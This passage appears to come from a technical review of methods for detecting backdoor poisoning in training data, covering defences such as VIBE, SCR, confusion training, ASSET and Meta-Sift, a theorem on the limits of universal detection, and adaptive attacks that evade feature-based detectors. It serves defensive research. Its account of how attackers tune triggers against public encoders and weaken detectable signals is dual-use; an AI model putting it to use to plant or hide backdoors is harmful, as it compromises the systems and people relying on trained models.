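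An attacker who expects a self-supervised encoder can train a similar one and adjust the trigger until poisoned images land near the center of the target class. If this works, their neighbors' labels match the wrong label. Wang and colleagues tested this attack on 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 images with patches of different sizes. Against their defence, a 3 × 3 patch succeeded 7% to 9% of the time, depending on the version, and an 11 × 11 patch, which covers about an eighth of the image, succeeded 33% to 38% of the time.

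Sabolić and colleagues ran a similar attack on GSSD, with an image-sized pattern mixed in at 20% strength. It succeeded every time on an undefended model but only 0.27% of the time after GSSD, which classified the poison as disruptive and removed all of it. The researchers suspect that a trigger strong enough to move frogs and trucks towards the airplanes also makes the poisoned images resemble each other, so they stand out as a group. The neighbor vote has no test for such a group, which may be why the large patches did better against it.

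In both experiments the attacker had to use a substitute encoder, because the defender's encoder starts from different random weights. Huang, Li and colleagues, whose defence also withstood an optimized trigger, think the trigger failed for this reason. A defender who downloads a public encoder such as CLIP loses this advantage, because the attacker can download the same encoder and adjust the trigger against it directly.

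### VIBE and the missing true label

GSSD makes a series of hard decisions about which class is a target, which type of poison is present and which images to keep, and a mistake at the start undoes everything after it. Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić (2025), in *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense*, replaced these decisions with probabilities. Their method, VIBE, treats every label in the dataset as a possibly corrupted version of a true label l that nobody has observed. The probability of the given label y for image x is then

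p(y|x) = Σ p(y|l, x) · p(l|x), summed over all classes l

The factor p(l|x) is the classifier the defender wants. The factor p(y|l, x) describes how true labels turn into given ones, including the attacker's rule.

VIBE alternates between two training steps. In the first, it estimates the true label of every image from the current classifier and the given label. It estimates all the labels together by solving an optimal transport problem, which finds the most probable assignments of images to classes while keeping the class totals equal to an estimate of the true class sizes. In the second step, it trains both factors on the estimated labels. This procedure can reach a bad solution from a bad starting point, so before alternating, VIBE trains the encoder on the poisoned images without labels. Images of the same kind then already have similar features when VIBE starts using the given labels.

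The estimated labels matched the true ones for 99% of CIFAR-10. Across eight attacks on that dataset, VIBE had an average attack success rate of 3.2% and an average accuracy of 94.3%. The best of five earlier defences had an attack success rate of 16%. GSSD was not among the five, but the two papers share six attacks on CIFAR-10, with the same kind of classifier and the same poisoning rates:

| Attack | Poisoning rate | GSSD: attack success | VIBE: attack success |
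|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 10% | 0.14% | 0.1% |
| Blend | 10% | 0.77% | 0.0% |
| WaNet | 10% | 1.35% | 0.7% |
| Adap-Patch | 1% | 0.23% | 8.6% |
| Adap-Blend | 1% | 0.22% | 9.0% |
| Label-consistent | 2.5% | 0.06% | 6.0% |

VIBE was slightly better than GSSD on the three simpler attacks and clearly worse on the others, but its accuracy was higher in every case, by 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points. It also works in situations that GSSD can't handle. It stopped BadNets at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and it reduced the success rate of an attack that gives every class a different target to 1.2%. The factor p(y|l) also showed which class the attacker had turned into which, and a human inspector could use this information.

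VIBE can serve as a detector if the defender flags every image whose estimated label differs from the given one. It caught 96% to 99% of the images poisoned by BadNets, Blend and WaNet, and flagged at most about 1% of clean images. With a tenth of the dataset poisoned, these rates give a precision of 90% or more.

The team also ran VIBE on frozen features from DINOv2, a large public encoder, and compared it with logistic regression on the same features. Attacks on logistic regression, which treats the given labels as correct, succeeded 6.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 57.7% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Attacks on VIBE succeeded less than 1% of the time on both. Good features made the problem much easier on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the defender still needed a method that doesn't assume the labels are correct.

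### When the label is correct

The disagreement test fails on clean-label poison because the labels are correct. The attacker's change to the image can still expose the poison.

In the label-consistent attack, the attacker takes a correctly labeled picture, say of an airplane, alters each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 so that a network no longer recognizes the airplane, and then adds the trigger. Because the picture's content is now hard to learn from, the classifier relies on the trigger instead. Huang, Li and colleagues argue that the altered airplanes resemble various other classes to a network, so they scatter among those classes in self-supervised feature space. According to Sabolić and colleagues, however, they gather outside the region of clean images.

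Huang, Li and colleagues ranked the target class by loss under their frozen encoder, and 37% of the 750 images with the highest loss were poisoned. Poison made up 25% of the class, so this is only a little better than picking at random. For the three dirty-label attacks, the figure was between 95% and 100%. The altered airplanes were still harder to fit than most images, since only 13 of the 1,250 had a loss low enough to get into the trusted half of the dataset. These results fit better with poison that is unusual but doesn't belong to any other class than with altered airplanes scattered among frogs and trucks. If they were scattered that way, their labels would disagree with their neighbors and they should be easy to find.

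VIBE uses the displacement directly, before training begins. It links each image to its 50 nearest neighbors in feature space, divides the resulting network into one more community than there are classes, and measures how far each community lies from the others. If the most distant one exceeds a threshold, the defender removes it. The step had these effects on attack success:

| Attack | Without the step | With the step |
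|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| SIG | 45.0% | 14.7% |
| CLBA | 89.3% | 14.1% |
| BadNets (wrong labels) | 0.4% | 0.4% |

SIG and CLBA are two other clean-label attacks. The decoupling defence, which has no such step, left them at 100% and 87.6%.

Displacement helps only if there are enough poisoned images to form a group. When the label-consistent attack poisoned 0.65% of the training set, about 6.5% of the target class, GSSD detected it with a threshold of 5% of a class but missed it with a threshold of 10%.

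The attacker's changes must also be large enough to affect the encoder's features. The VIBE paper argues that they always will be, because a clean-label attack has to alter its images heavily to succeed. That may be true of image classifiers like those in these experiments, but in the CLIP experiments on captioned images, adding a patch to otherwise unaltered pictures with correct captions succeeded 95% of the time. The speech data could have the same problem. DINO evidently grouped clips by their words despite a clap at 10% volume, which is why the vote worked so well against wrong labels. If an attacker added that clap to genuine recordings of "left", the clips would probably stay among other recordings of "left", and neither their labels nor their positions would reveal the attack.

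## Detectors that use trusted samples or watch training

Suppose 300 recordings of "left" start with a faint click. An attacker may have added it as a trigger, or one contributor may have had a noisy microphone. In both cases the labels are correct and the clips lie among other recordings of "left", perhaps in a small group of their own. Statistics from the suspect data can reveal the group, but not which explanation is right. If the click also appears in a trusted sample, whose recordings the defender knows to be clean, the microphone is the more likely explanation.

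In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) show that the lowest error any detector can achieve is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the clean and poisoned distributions. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If poisoned examples never occur naturally in clean data, TV is 1 and a perfect detector exists. The theorem provides no method for finding this detector, but a clean sample at least gives information about one of the two distributions.

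### Rebuilding each example from clean ones

SCR, the detector that Yang and colleagues propose, uses the trusted sample to explain away as much of each example as possible. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the suspect data and compute features for every suspect and trusted example.
2. For an example with features h, find the mixture of trusted examples with the same label that comes closest to h. The weights αⱼ can't be negative, must add up to 1, and minimize ‖h − Σ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖². The second term keeps the mixture from leaning on just a few trusted examples.
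3. Subtract the mixture from h. What is left is the residual r.
4. For each class, fit a mixture of two Gaussians to the residuals, p(r) = (1 − π) N(0, I) + π N(u, I). The first component describes residuals scattered around zero, and the second describes a group that shares a shift u.
5. Compute the strength of each class's shift, ‖u‖/√d for d features. Inspect a class further only if its strength exceeds the median over all classes by more than ten times the median absolute deviation.
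6. In those classes, score each example by how far its residual extends in the direction of u, and flag the scores above a threshold.

The threshold also comes from the trusted sample. The defender rebuilds each trusted example from the others and scores the residuals in the same way. If the m scores have mean s̄ and standard deviation σ, the threshold is s̄ + tσ√(1 + 1/m), where t is the 99th percentile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With 30 trusted examples, the threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and about 1% of clean examples should exceed it.

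The invented class on which spectral signatures failed shows why the subtraction helps. Its clean examples lie at (±3, ±1) and its poisoned ones at (0, 5), and the large clean variation in the first feature hid the poison. Suppose the defender has one trusted example at each of the four clean points and λ is 0. Mixtures of the trusted examples can then rebuild every clean example exactly, so the subtraction removes all the clean variation. The closest mixture to a poisoned example is (0, 1), which leaves a residual of (0, 4).

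With real features, clean examples leave residuals too, because mixtures of 30 trusted examples can vary in at most 29 directions and the features have many more. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many examples share. When Yang and colleagues instead scored examples by the size of the residual, the average true positive rate fell from over 99% to 70% on CIFAR-10, 16% on CIFAR-100 and 25% on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class reduced version of ImageNet. When they replaced the mixture with the nearest trusted example, they caught only 18% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and none on the other two datasets.

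### SCR against eight other detectors

Yang and colleagues ran twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other datasets, mostly at poisoning rates of 1% or 5%, and kept only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time. Detectors that use clean data received 30 examples per class. The table gives average true and false positive rates, in percent:

| Detector | What it examines | Needs clean data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
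|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | Changes in predictions when parts of the network are switched off | Yes | 74.1 / 19.9 | 54.8 / 2.5 | 53.0 / 4.1 |
| SCAn | Two groups within a class, given the variation that all classes share | Yes | 40.0 / 0.0 | 65.9 / 0.0 | 65.7 / 0.0 |
| Beatrix | Correlations between activations | Yes | 81.2 / 3.9 | 37.4 / 3.7 | 53.7 / 10.6 |
| SAM-Beatrix | The same, after training that amplifies the backdoor | Yes | 83.2 / 5.0 | 68.8 / 5.1 | 77.8 / 5.0 |
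| AGPD | Gradients of activations | Yes | 71.2 / 4.1 | 43.3 / 0.2 | 63.9 / 15.8 |
| Confusion training | Labels that remain easy to learn | Yes | 80.3 / 2.8 | 62.0 / 1.3 | 87.0 / 1.2 |
| FLARE | Activations from several layers | No | 41.3 / 10.3 | 52.7 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 0.3 |
| SPECTRE | Whitened features | No | 86.0 / 3.1 | 65.6 / 0.6 | 66.1 / 0.3 |
| SCR | Shared residual shifts | Yes | 99.7 / 2.0 | 99.9 / 0.4 | 99.8 / 0.2 |

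SCR's worst result for any attack was 98.2%, and it flagged nothing on the three unpoisoned datasets. FLARE, the only detector in the table that was given only the suspect data, did poorly. That is consistent with the argument for using a trusted sample. But SPECTRE had the second-highest true positive rate on CIFAR-10 without one, although it was given the target class and the amount of poison.

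The false positive rates are low overall, but the losses are concentrated in the target class. BAAT, one of the attacks on CIFAR-10, uses a natural-looking attribute of the image as its trigger and keeps the labels correct. SCR caught all 500 images it poisoned, with a false positive rate of 2.44%, or about 1,200 clean images. Only the target class passed the screening step, so those images must all have come from its 4,500 clean ones. SCR discarded about 27% of that class's clean images, although the threshold was meant to discard 1%. Yang and colleagues explain that the direction u is fitted to the suspect examples, so even clean ones tend to score higher along it than the trusted ones do. Without the screening step, SCR flagged 47% to 63% of all clean images.

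After filtering and retraining, attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. Overall accuracy was close to that of a model trained on clean data. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy on the target class averaged 93.0%, compared with 95.3% when only the poisoned images were removed.

Screening also assumes that one class stands out from the rest. If an attack gave every class its own target, the median would rise along with the individual shifts, and screening might select no class for inspection. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

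### Watching which examples are easy to learn

SCR trains its classifier in the ordinary way and analyzes the result. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, criticize detectors that train on the poisoned data as usual and then rely on the poison standing out. In their tests, SPECTRE caught at least 78% of the poison in each of eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, but none in four of nine attacks on a dataset of traffic signs. They argue that the defender controls training and can use it to make poisoned samples differ from clean ones.

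The simplest detector that watches training records only the loss and flags examples that the model fits unusually early, on the theory that a trigger is easier to learn than an object. It needs no clean data. Pan and colleagues tested the idea by turning ABL, a training defence from 2021, into a detector. On CIFAR-10 it caught 93% of the images with a faint overlaid picture, 28% of those with a slight warp and none of those from Narcissus, a clean-label attack that the model learns more slowly.

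The assumption that poisoned examples have low loss early in training can also be backwards. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) chose 1,000 supposedly clean images by taking those with the highest early loss in each class. When a fifth of the labels were randomly wrong, about 90% of the chosen images were mislabeled. Random wrong labels are hard to learn, which is how Razmi and Xiong's autoencoder finds them. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether to distrust examples with low loss or high loss.

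Qi and colleagues' confusion training uses a clean sample to make honest examples hard to learn. In the speech dataset, the defender would take clean recordings of "left" and label them "stop", "no" or any other word but "left". A model trained on enough of these can no longer rely on the spoken word, but the rule that a clap means "left" still works because none of the clean recordings contains a clap.

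The defender first trains a model normally on the suspect data. Training then continues on pairs of batches, one from the suspect data with its given labels and one from the clean sample with wrong labels, using the loss

[ ℓ(suspect batch) + (λ − 1) · ℓ(mislabeled clean batch) ] / λ

With λ above 2, the mislabeled batch has more weight. Its labels change at every step so that the model can't memorize them. At the end, the defender flags each suspect example whose given label the model still predicts. With ten classes, a model that guessed at random would match a clean example's label 10% of the time. Because the mislabeled batch never uses an example's correct label, the model does worse than random guessing on clean data, so the false positive rate can fall below 10%.

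The full method repeats this several times, each time dropping the examples with the highest loss so that poison makes up more of what remains. The clean sample doesn't need class labels because the first model can label it well enough.

With 2,000 clean images, confusion training caught at least 94% of the poison in every attack on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, and flagged at most 3.5% of the clean training images. It also worked on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet and on malware data. With only 250 clean images, it caught 84% to 100% of the poison on CIFAR-10 but flagged up to 21% of the clean training images. It was reliable with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121.

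These results are hard to reconcile with the comparison table. Yang and colleagues gave confusion training 300 clean images on CIFAR-10, and it caught none of the poison from Adap-Blend. Qi and colleagues report that it caught 93% of the poison from an attack of the same name, using 250 clean images. The attack settings and the tuning probably differed, and a method this sensitive to the choice of network may also be sensitive to who runs it. The averages for the rival detectors are best read as the results Yang's team could get with them.

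### Pushing clean and poisoned examples apart

Confusion training works only if the model retains the link between the trigger and its label when it loses the ordinary features. The Narcissus attack breaks this assumption because its trigger is optimized to resemble the features of the target class. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, the attack poisoned 25 of 50,000 images and succeeded 99.7% of the time, and confusion training detected none of the poisoned images.

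Their own detector, ASSET, trains a model toward two opposite goals. One step lowers a loss on a batch of clean examples, the next raises the same loss on a batch of suspect examples, and the two steps alternate. Clean examples in the suspect data resemble the trusted ones, so for them the two effects roughly cancel. Poisoned examples are subject only to the second, and their loss rises. When the data has no labels, the loss is the variance of the model's outputs,

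L(x) = (1/k) Σ (fᵢ(x) − f̄(x))²

where fᵢ(x) is the output for class i, f̄(x) is their mean and k is the number of outputs. The model learns to give flat outputs for clean examples and uneven ones for poisoned examples. If the suspect data has labels, the second step uses them and raises the ordinary classification loss instead.

This works badly for rare poison, because raising the loss on a batch that is nearly all clean mainly affects clean examples. ASSET therefore adds an inner step, which trains a small network on features from a model trained on the poisoned data. The network learns to output 0 for trusted examples and 1 for suspect ones. Clean examples appear in both groups, so they are trained toward both labels, while poison is trained only toward 1. The examples with the highest outputs are therefore mostly poison, and ASSET raises the loss only on those.

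To set the final threshold, the defender puts aside the half of the examples with the highest loss, fits a Gaussian to the rest, and flags every example that is extremely improbable under it. This assumes that at most half the data is poisoned but doesn't require an estimate of the actual poisoning rate.

With 1,000 unlabeled clean images, ASSET caught 92% of the Narcissus poison, while none of the seven other detectors caught more than 12%. Over seven attacks, ASSET caught 95.8% on average, compared with 83.5% for confusion training. The whole gap comes from Narcissus, because confusion training caught slightly more on the other six attacks, averaging 97.5% to ASSET's 96.4%, but ASSET raised about a third as many false alarms on those six. ASSET also worked better with large amounts of poison. When half the dataset carried a small patch, it missed 4 of the 25,000 poisoned images, while confusion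 training missed all of them.

ASSET also works on data without class labels. When Pan and colleagues poisoned the images used to train a SimCLR encoder, ASSET caught an average of 95% of the poison across three attacks, while the next best detector caught 26%. Two of the three attacks barely worked, which made them hard to detect but also not very dangerous. Against CTRL, which succeeded 81% of the time, ASSET caught 97% of the poison and the runner-up caught 73%.

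### Asking a model whether the label fits

If poisoned images have wrong labels, a defender can use general knowledge about what images show in place of a clean sample. *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this with InstructBLIP, a multimodal language model that answers questions about pictures. ChatGPT first writes questions for each label. For "airplane", one question is whether the object is designed for flying. InstructBLIP answers these questions for every image with that label and also responds to two general prompts, such as a request to describe the image. ChatGPT judges whether the general answers fit the label. VDC flags the image if fewer than half of all the answers match what the label implies. For a frog labeled "airplane", almost none of the answers should match, whether or not the image contains a trigger.

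On CIFAR-10 with 9% poison, VDC caught 99.9% of the poisoned images and flagged 2.75% of the clean ones. The false positive rate was the same for all six attacks because VDC never trains on the suspect data, so the poison can't affect its answers about clean images. Confusion training, with a clean sample equal to 4% of the dataset, caught 97.9% and flagged only 0.5% of clean images. But on a set of ten dog breeds, confusion training caught 63%, while VDC caught 98.7% and flagged 4.1% of clean images.

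VDC also found 92% to 99.6% of ordinary labeling mistakes, which is useful for cleaning a dataset but means that a flagged image is not evidence of an attack. With six questions per image, checking CIFAR-10 requires 300,000 answers from the multimodal model and 100,000 judgments from ChatGPT. Zhu and colleagues expect the method to improve as language models do, but they acknowledge that it can't detect clean-label attacks. Better models will not change that, because the images in these attacks match their labels.

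### Where clean samples come from

Qi and colleagues suggest that defenders take and label their own photographs or collect data from a trustworthy source. Trusted data is usually easier to get in experiments. Pan and colleagues, for example, drew their clean images from the test set of the same benchmark as the suspect data, so both came from one distribution.

A defender's own photographs may differ from web images in lighting, resolution or subject. ASSET's two steps cancel only for suspect examples that resemble the trusted ones, so clean images that don't resemble them would look like poison. SCR might still work if the difference affects every class equally, since that would also raise the median shift. A difference in only one class is a bigger problem. If all the trusted airplanes are parked and many of the suspect ones are flying, the flying ones could share a residual shift just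 as poisoned images do.

The number of clean examples also matters. SCR's true positive rate levels off at about 30 per class, or 300 images for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for CIFAR-100. Both datasets have 50,000 training images, so for CIFAR-100 the defender needs a trusted set 6% the size of the training set.

Taking the sample from the suspect data avoids the difference in distribution but risks including poison. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one poisoned example. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that looks for traces of triggers in an image's frequency spectrum. It caught 99.95% of the poison when given 100 clean images, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. A training method for mislabeled data was less fragile, losing only nine points of accuracy when 20 of its 100 trusted examples had wrong labels.

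SCR is vulnerable if a poisoned example at (0, 5) gets into the trusted sample of the invented class. It can then rebuild every other poisoned example from that one, so their residuals disappear.

Human inspection doesn't make a sample pure enough. Zeng and colleagues gave professional annotators 1,000 images each, 100 of them poisoned. The annotators missed over 86% of subtle clean-label poison and about 11% of dirty-label backdoors, and they rejected about 9% of clean images. At these rates, the images that pass inspection would still be about 1.3% poisoned for dirty-label backdoors and about 9.5% for clean-label attacks, the latter hardly better than the original 10%.

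Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, selects a clean subset automatically. It relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean examples will predict poisoned ones badly. The best split of the data is therefore the one where a model trained on one part has the highest loss on the other. Trying every split is impossible, so each example i gets a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1, and the method looks for weights that maximize

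Σ (1 − vᵢ) · L(θ, zᵢ), where θ minimizes Σ vᵢ · L(θ, zᵢ)

Here L(θ, zᵢ) is the loss of a model with parameters θ on example zᵢ. Examples with high weights train the model and those with low weights test it. A small network sets each weight from the example's loss. Meta-Sift trains five pairs of model and weighting network and applies them to randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of the images. It then averages the weights and keeps the highest-weighted examples of each class.

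Finding clean examples is easier than finding poisoned ones because a method can leave out any doubtful example. Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned. The selection took about 500 seconds. Using these images, the frequency detector caught 88.5% of the poison from a patch attack, compared with 89.3% using a completely clean sample and 44.9% using a random sample.

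Larger selections are more likely to include poisoned images. On the traffic signs, Meta-Sift could select about 4,000 clean images when the attacker had only switched labels, but against Narcissus its precision began to fall at about 2,000, or 5% of the dataset. SCR needed 6% on CIFAR-100, which is past that point, though the datasets differ. The selected images are also likely to be typical and easy for the model to fit, so they may not cover the unusual but clean examples that a trusted sample is supposed to account for.

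SCR, confusion training and ASSET are only partly unsupervised because they need a trusted sample, which is a set of examples that someone has marked as clean. They don't need anyone to identify poisoned examples. VDC doesn't require the defender to mark any examples, but it relies on models that other people trained. Pairing a detector with Meta-Sift also removes the need for marked examples, but it assumes that most of the data is clean and that a model trained on the clean part will fail on the rest.

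## Whether a general detector is possible

Confusion training assumes that a model can lose the ordinary features and keep the trigger. SCR assumes that poisoned examples share a shift, and Meta-Sift assumes that a model trained on clean examples will fail on poisoned ones. A defender who doesn't know what attack to expect would prefer a detector that needs no such assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no such detector can exist, and Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a version of the claim in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. Attackers have also broken some of the common assumptions in practice. Most researchers who have responded accept that a detector has to assume something, and look for assumptions that are hard for an attacker to violate.

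### Triggers that are ordinary features

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. A classifier trained on these pictures learned to associate hats with cats, so adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed its prediction toward "cat". The altered pictures are fairly realistic and correctly labeled. If cat owners had uploaded exactly the same pictures themselves, the dataset would be identical, so any detector would give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

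An attacker may not need to alter the training data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and pasting a small tennis ball into another photograph can make a classifier label the whole photograph "tennis ball". Deer antlers have a similar effect on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The birthday cakes in CC3M created a similar rule by accident.

Whether someone tampered with the data is a separate question from whether someone can control the model by adding a pattern to its input. For the hats, only the answer to the first question depends on who made the pictures. A defender who just wants a model that hats can't fool could treat both versions of the dataset alike. But discarding the examples that create a natural trigger can do more harm than good, because a model trained without pictures of tennis balls won't recognize one.

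A red square in the corner of 500 photographs of frogs labeled "airplane" is much easier to judge, because people know that frogs aren't airplanes and that photographs of frogs don't normally have red squares. But this judgment relies on knowledge about natural images, and Khaddaj and colleagues claim only that a detector needs some knowledge of this sort.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler and colleagues turn the claim into a statistical problem. Clean examples come from a distribution P₀ and poisoned ones from a distribution P_b. Someone flips a fair coin. On heads, all N training examples come from P₀. On tails, each example comes from P_b with probability γ, the poisoning rate, and from P₀ otherwise. The detector predicts how the coin landed, and its error is the probability that the prediction is wrong, which is ½ for random guessing.

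This is easier than finding the poisoned examples, because a method that found them reliably would also reveal whether there were any. Pichler and colleagues consider four types of detector, each with at least as much information as the one before:

| Type | What the detector can use |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and M extra clean examples |
| 1 | The training set and M extra clean examples |
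| 2 | The training set and the exact clean distribution P₀ |
| 3 | The training set, P₀ and the poisoned distribution P_b |

Detectors with a trusted sample, such as SCR, are of type 1. Type 3 is a standard problem, and the best solution is known: compare how probable the dataset is under each hypothesis. The formula ½(1 − TV), which the ASSET paper (Pan et al.) uses, describes a detector with this much information, but a defender who had P_b would already know the attack.

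The main theorem is about type 2. It requires a single detector to keep its error at or below α for every pair of P₀ and P_b whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. A small β means that the clean and poisoned distributions hardly overlap. If |X| is the number of possible inputs, such a detector can exist only if

N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √( ¼ (ln 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) · ln(1/(2α)) )

Take one million possible inputs, β = 0.1 and an error of at most 0.05. Then ln(2α) = ln 0.1 ≈ −2.303, and the bound is

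−1.15 + √( 1.33 + 99,999 × 2.303 ) ≈ −1.15 + 479.85 ≈ 478.7

The detector therefore needs at least 479 training examples. If the number of possible inputs is infinite, no finite dataset is large enough, and no detector of this kind can do better than random guessing.

The bound doesn't depend on M, the number of extra clean examples. It applies even to a type 2 detector, which is given the exact clean distribution and so has more information than any number of clean examples could provide. Clean examples show what clean data looks like, but detection is hard here because the attacker's distribution could be almost anything.

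The proof uses a simple attack. Suppose all million inputs are equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks 100,000 of them at random and draws all the poison from this pool. Any single poisoned example is then an ordinary clean input, so the only sign of the attack is that some inputs repeat too often. As with shared birthdays in a group, repeats are rare until the number of draws approaches the square root of the pool's size, which is about 316 here. Even if all 479 examples came from the pool, the chance of no repeats would still be roughly 32%.

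So 479 is a minimum and may be far too few. Pichler and colleagues also prove that a type 2 detector exists whenever

α > 2|X| · exp( −2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|² )

With the same numbers and γ = 1, this guarantees detection only with at least about 11 trillion examples. The number of examples actually needed is between the two figures.

For images, even the minimum is impossibly large. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible pictures. With β = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the bound requires at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images. For handwritten digits reduced to pure black and white, the bound is still 10¹¹⁶, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Of the datasets that Pichler and colleagues checked, only very small tables have a bound that could be met in practice. The iris flower measurements in a classic statistics dataset, for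 example, have about two million possible combinations, and their bound is in the tens.

### What "universal" requires

The theorem rules out a detector that works for every clean distribution and every attack. Pichler and colleagues call this universal, or adversary-unaware, detection and describe trying to build it as "an exercise in futility". They also note that detection can work in specific settings, as many published methods show.

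The requirement is stricter than a defender needs. In the proof, clean data is spread evenly over all possible inputs, which for images means random noise, but a detector for photographs doesn't have to work on noise. The poison is also a random set of inputs with no common trigger. A model trained on it might not learn a rule the attacker could use, in which case a defender can reasonably ignore the attack.

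Pichler and colleagues give a small example of a successful attack. A classifier has to separate two clouds of points in a plane, and the detector measures every point along one fixed direction and tests whether the measurements follow the expected distribution. The attacker switches labels and moves the points so that these measurements keep the same distribution. With 150 points and a poisoning rate of 50%, the attack changed the classifier's decision boundary, but the test gave a p-value of 0.24 and raised no alarm. A method that also checked other directions could have detected the change. The example shows how an attacker can exploit a known detector, but not how much harder this becomes when the detector checks many things at once.

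Restricting the possible distributions can also make clean examples useful again. Pichler and colleagues show that if an algorithm can learn out-of-distribution detection for a restricted family of distributions, then a type 1 detector with enough clean examples can get its error as close as desired to that of a type 3 detector. A trusted sample therefore helps a defender who can already rule out most possible distributions. This is a reason to state a detector's assumptions and test them separately.

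Pichler and colleagues also point out that the published results for nearly all defences cover only backdoored models, so nobody knows how often these defences raise false alarms. SCR is an exception because its tests included three unpoisoned datasets.

### Attacks on latent separability

An assumption can hold for every known attack and still fail once attackers have a reason to break it. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested this for detectors that look for poison in a classifier's features. Earlier attackers had hidden poison from such detectors by controlling the whole training process. Qi and colleagues examined whether attackers who could only alter the training data could do the same.

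They suggest that poison usually stands out because training amplifies the trigger, as Tran and colleagues had argued, and because the model can learn the trigger as a shortcut unconnected to the features it uses for ordinary pictures. Their attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, weaken both effects. Some pictures with a trigger keep their correct labels, so the trigger alone no longer predicts the label and the model has to combine it with the picture's content. The triggers in the training data are also weaker and more varied than the one the attacker uses later, which helps the attack succeed and keeps the poisoned examples from forming a tight cluster.

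The team compared these attacks with six ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, using 150 poisoned images each time, or about 0.3% of the training set. For Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, the 150 don't include the trigger images that keep their correct labels. The table gives the percentage of the 150 that each detector removed:

| Detector | Six ordinary attacks | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
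| Activation clustering | 0–100 | 0 | 0 |
| SCAn | 0–100 | 0 | 0 |
| SPECTRE | 96–100 | 6.9 | 0 |

After filtering and retraining, Adap-Blend still succeeded at least 62% of the time and Adap-Patch at least 93%. Silhouette scores, which measure how well two groups separate, were between 0.26 and 0.47 for the ordinary attacks and about 0.1 for the new ones.

The small number of poisoned images doesn't explain the result on its own. SPECTRE removed 84% of the poison from an ordinary blending attack that used only 50 poisoned images, and 67% from Adap-Blend when Qi and colleagues left out the correctly labeled images containing the trigger.

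Adding more of the correctly labeled images made Adap-Blend harder to detect but reduced its success rate on an undefended model from 89% to as low as 56.5%. Both attacks also became much easier to detect with around 1,000 poisoned images, because the model still learned a strong signal for the trigger. The features of poisoned and clean images never mixed completely, and the two groups still differed when a boundary was fitted using the true list of poisoned images. The paper leaves open whether an attacker can remove this difference by poisoning alone.

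### Assuming that the attack works

Latent separability is one of four kinds of assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues find in existing defences. They argue that each one also shows an attacker how to defeat the defence:

| What the defence assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate in a network's features | The attacker reduces the separation |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | The attacker uses something else, such as a hat |
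| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean data | Poisoned examples with correct labels may improve it |
| Features that matter are common in clean data | Many useful features are rare |

The last assumption supports defences with mathematical guarantees. One approach divides the training set into parts, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. If 70 of 100 models vote "frog" and 30 vote "airplane", an attacker has to change at least 20 votes to prevent a "frog" majority. Each poisoned example affects only one model, so this takes at least 20 poisoned examples, whatever the trigger looks like. But each model learns from a small part of the data and may miss rare features. Khaddaj and colleagues note that the approach reduces accuracy and that the guarantee covers only a small number of poisoned examples.

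They propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is anything that an input either has or lacks, such as a hat or a red square. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly k training examples have it, leaving out the example under test. The output is the margin by which the given label beats the others. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such example:

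s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose the average margin for pictures with a red square is −4 when no training picture has one and +6 when 500 do. The margin rises by 10 over 500 pictures, so the strength averages 0.02 per picture. A backdoor that works must produce a large rise like this, because the model responds to the trigger only after poisoning. The assumption is therefore tied to the attack's success. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if another feature with the same number of examples were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to look for the weaker one first.

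This argument works best for a defender who wants to remove vulnerabilities, but someone looking for tampering has a reason to flag the planted feature rather than a natural one. Khaddaj and colleagues give pictures of a rare dog breed as an example of a strong natural feature, since each new picture quickly improves accuracy on that breed. A detector that removes the strongest feature from a clean dataset could discard that breed's pictures.

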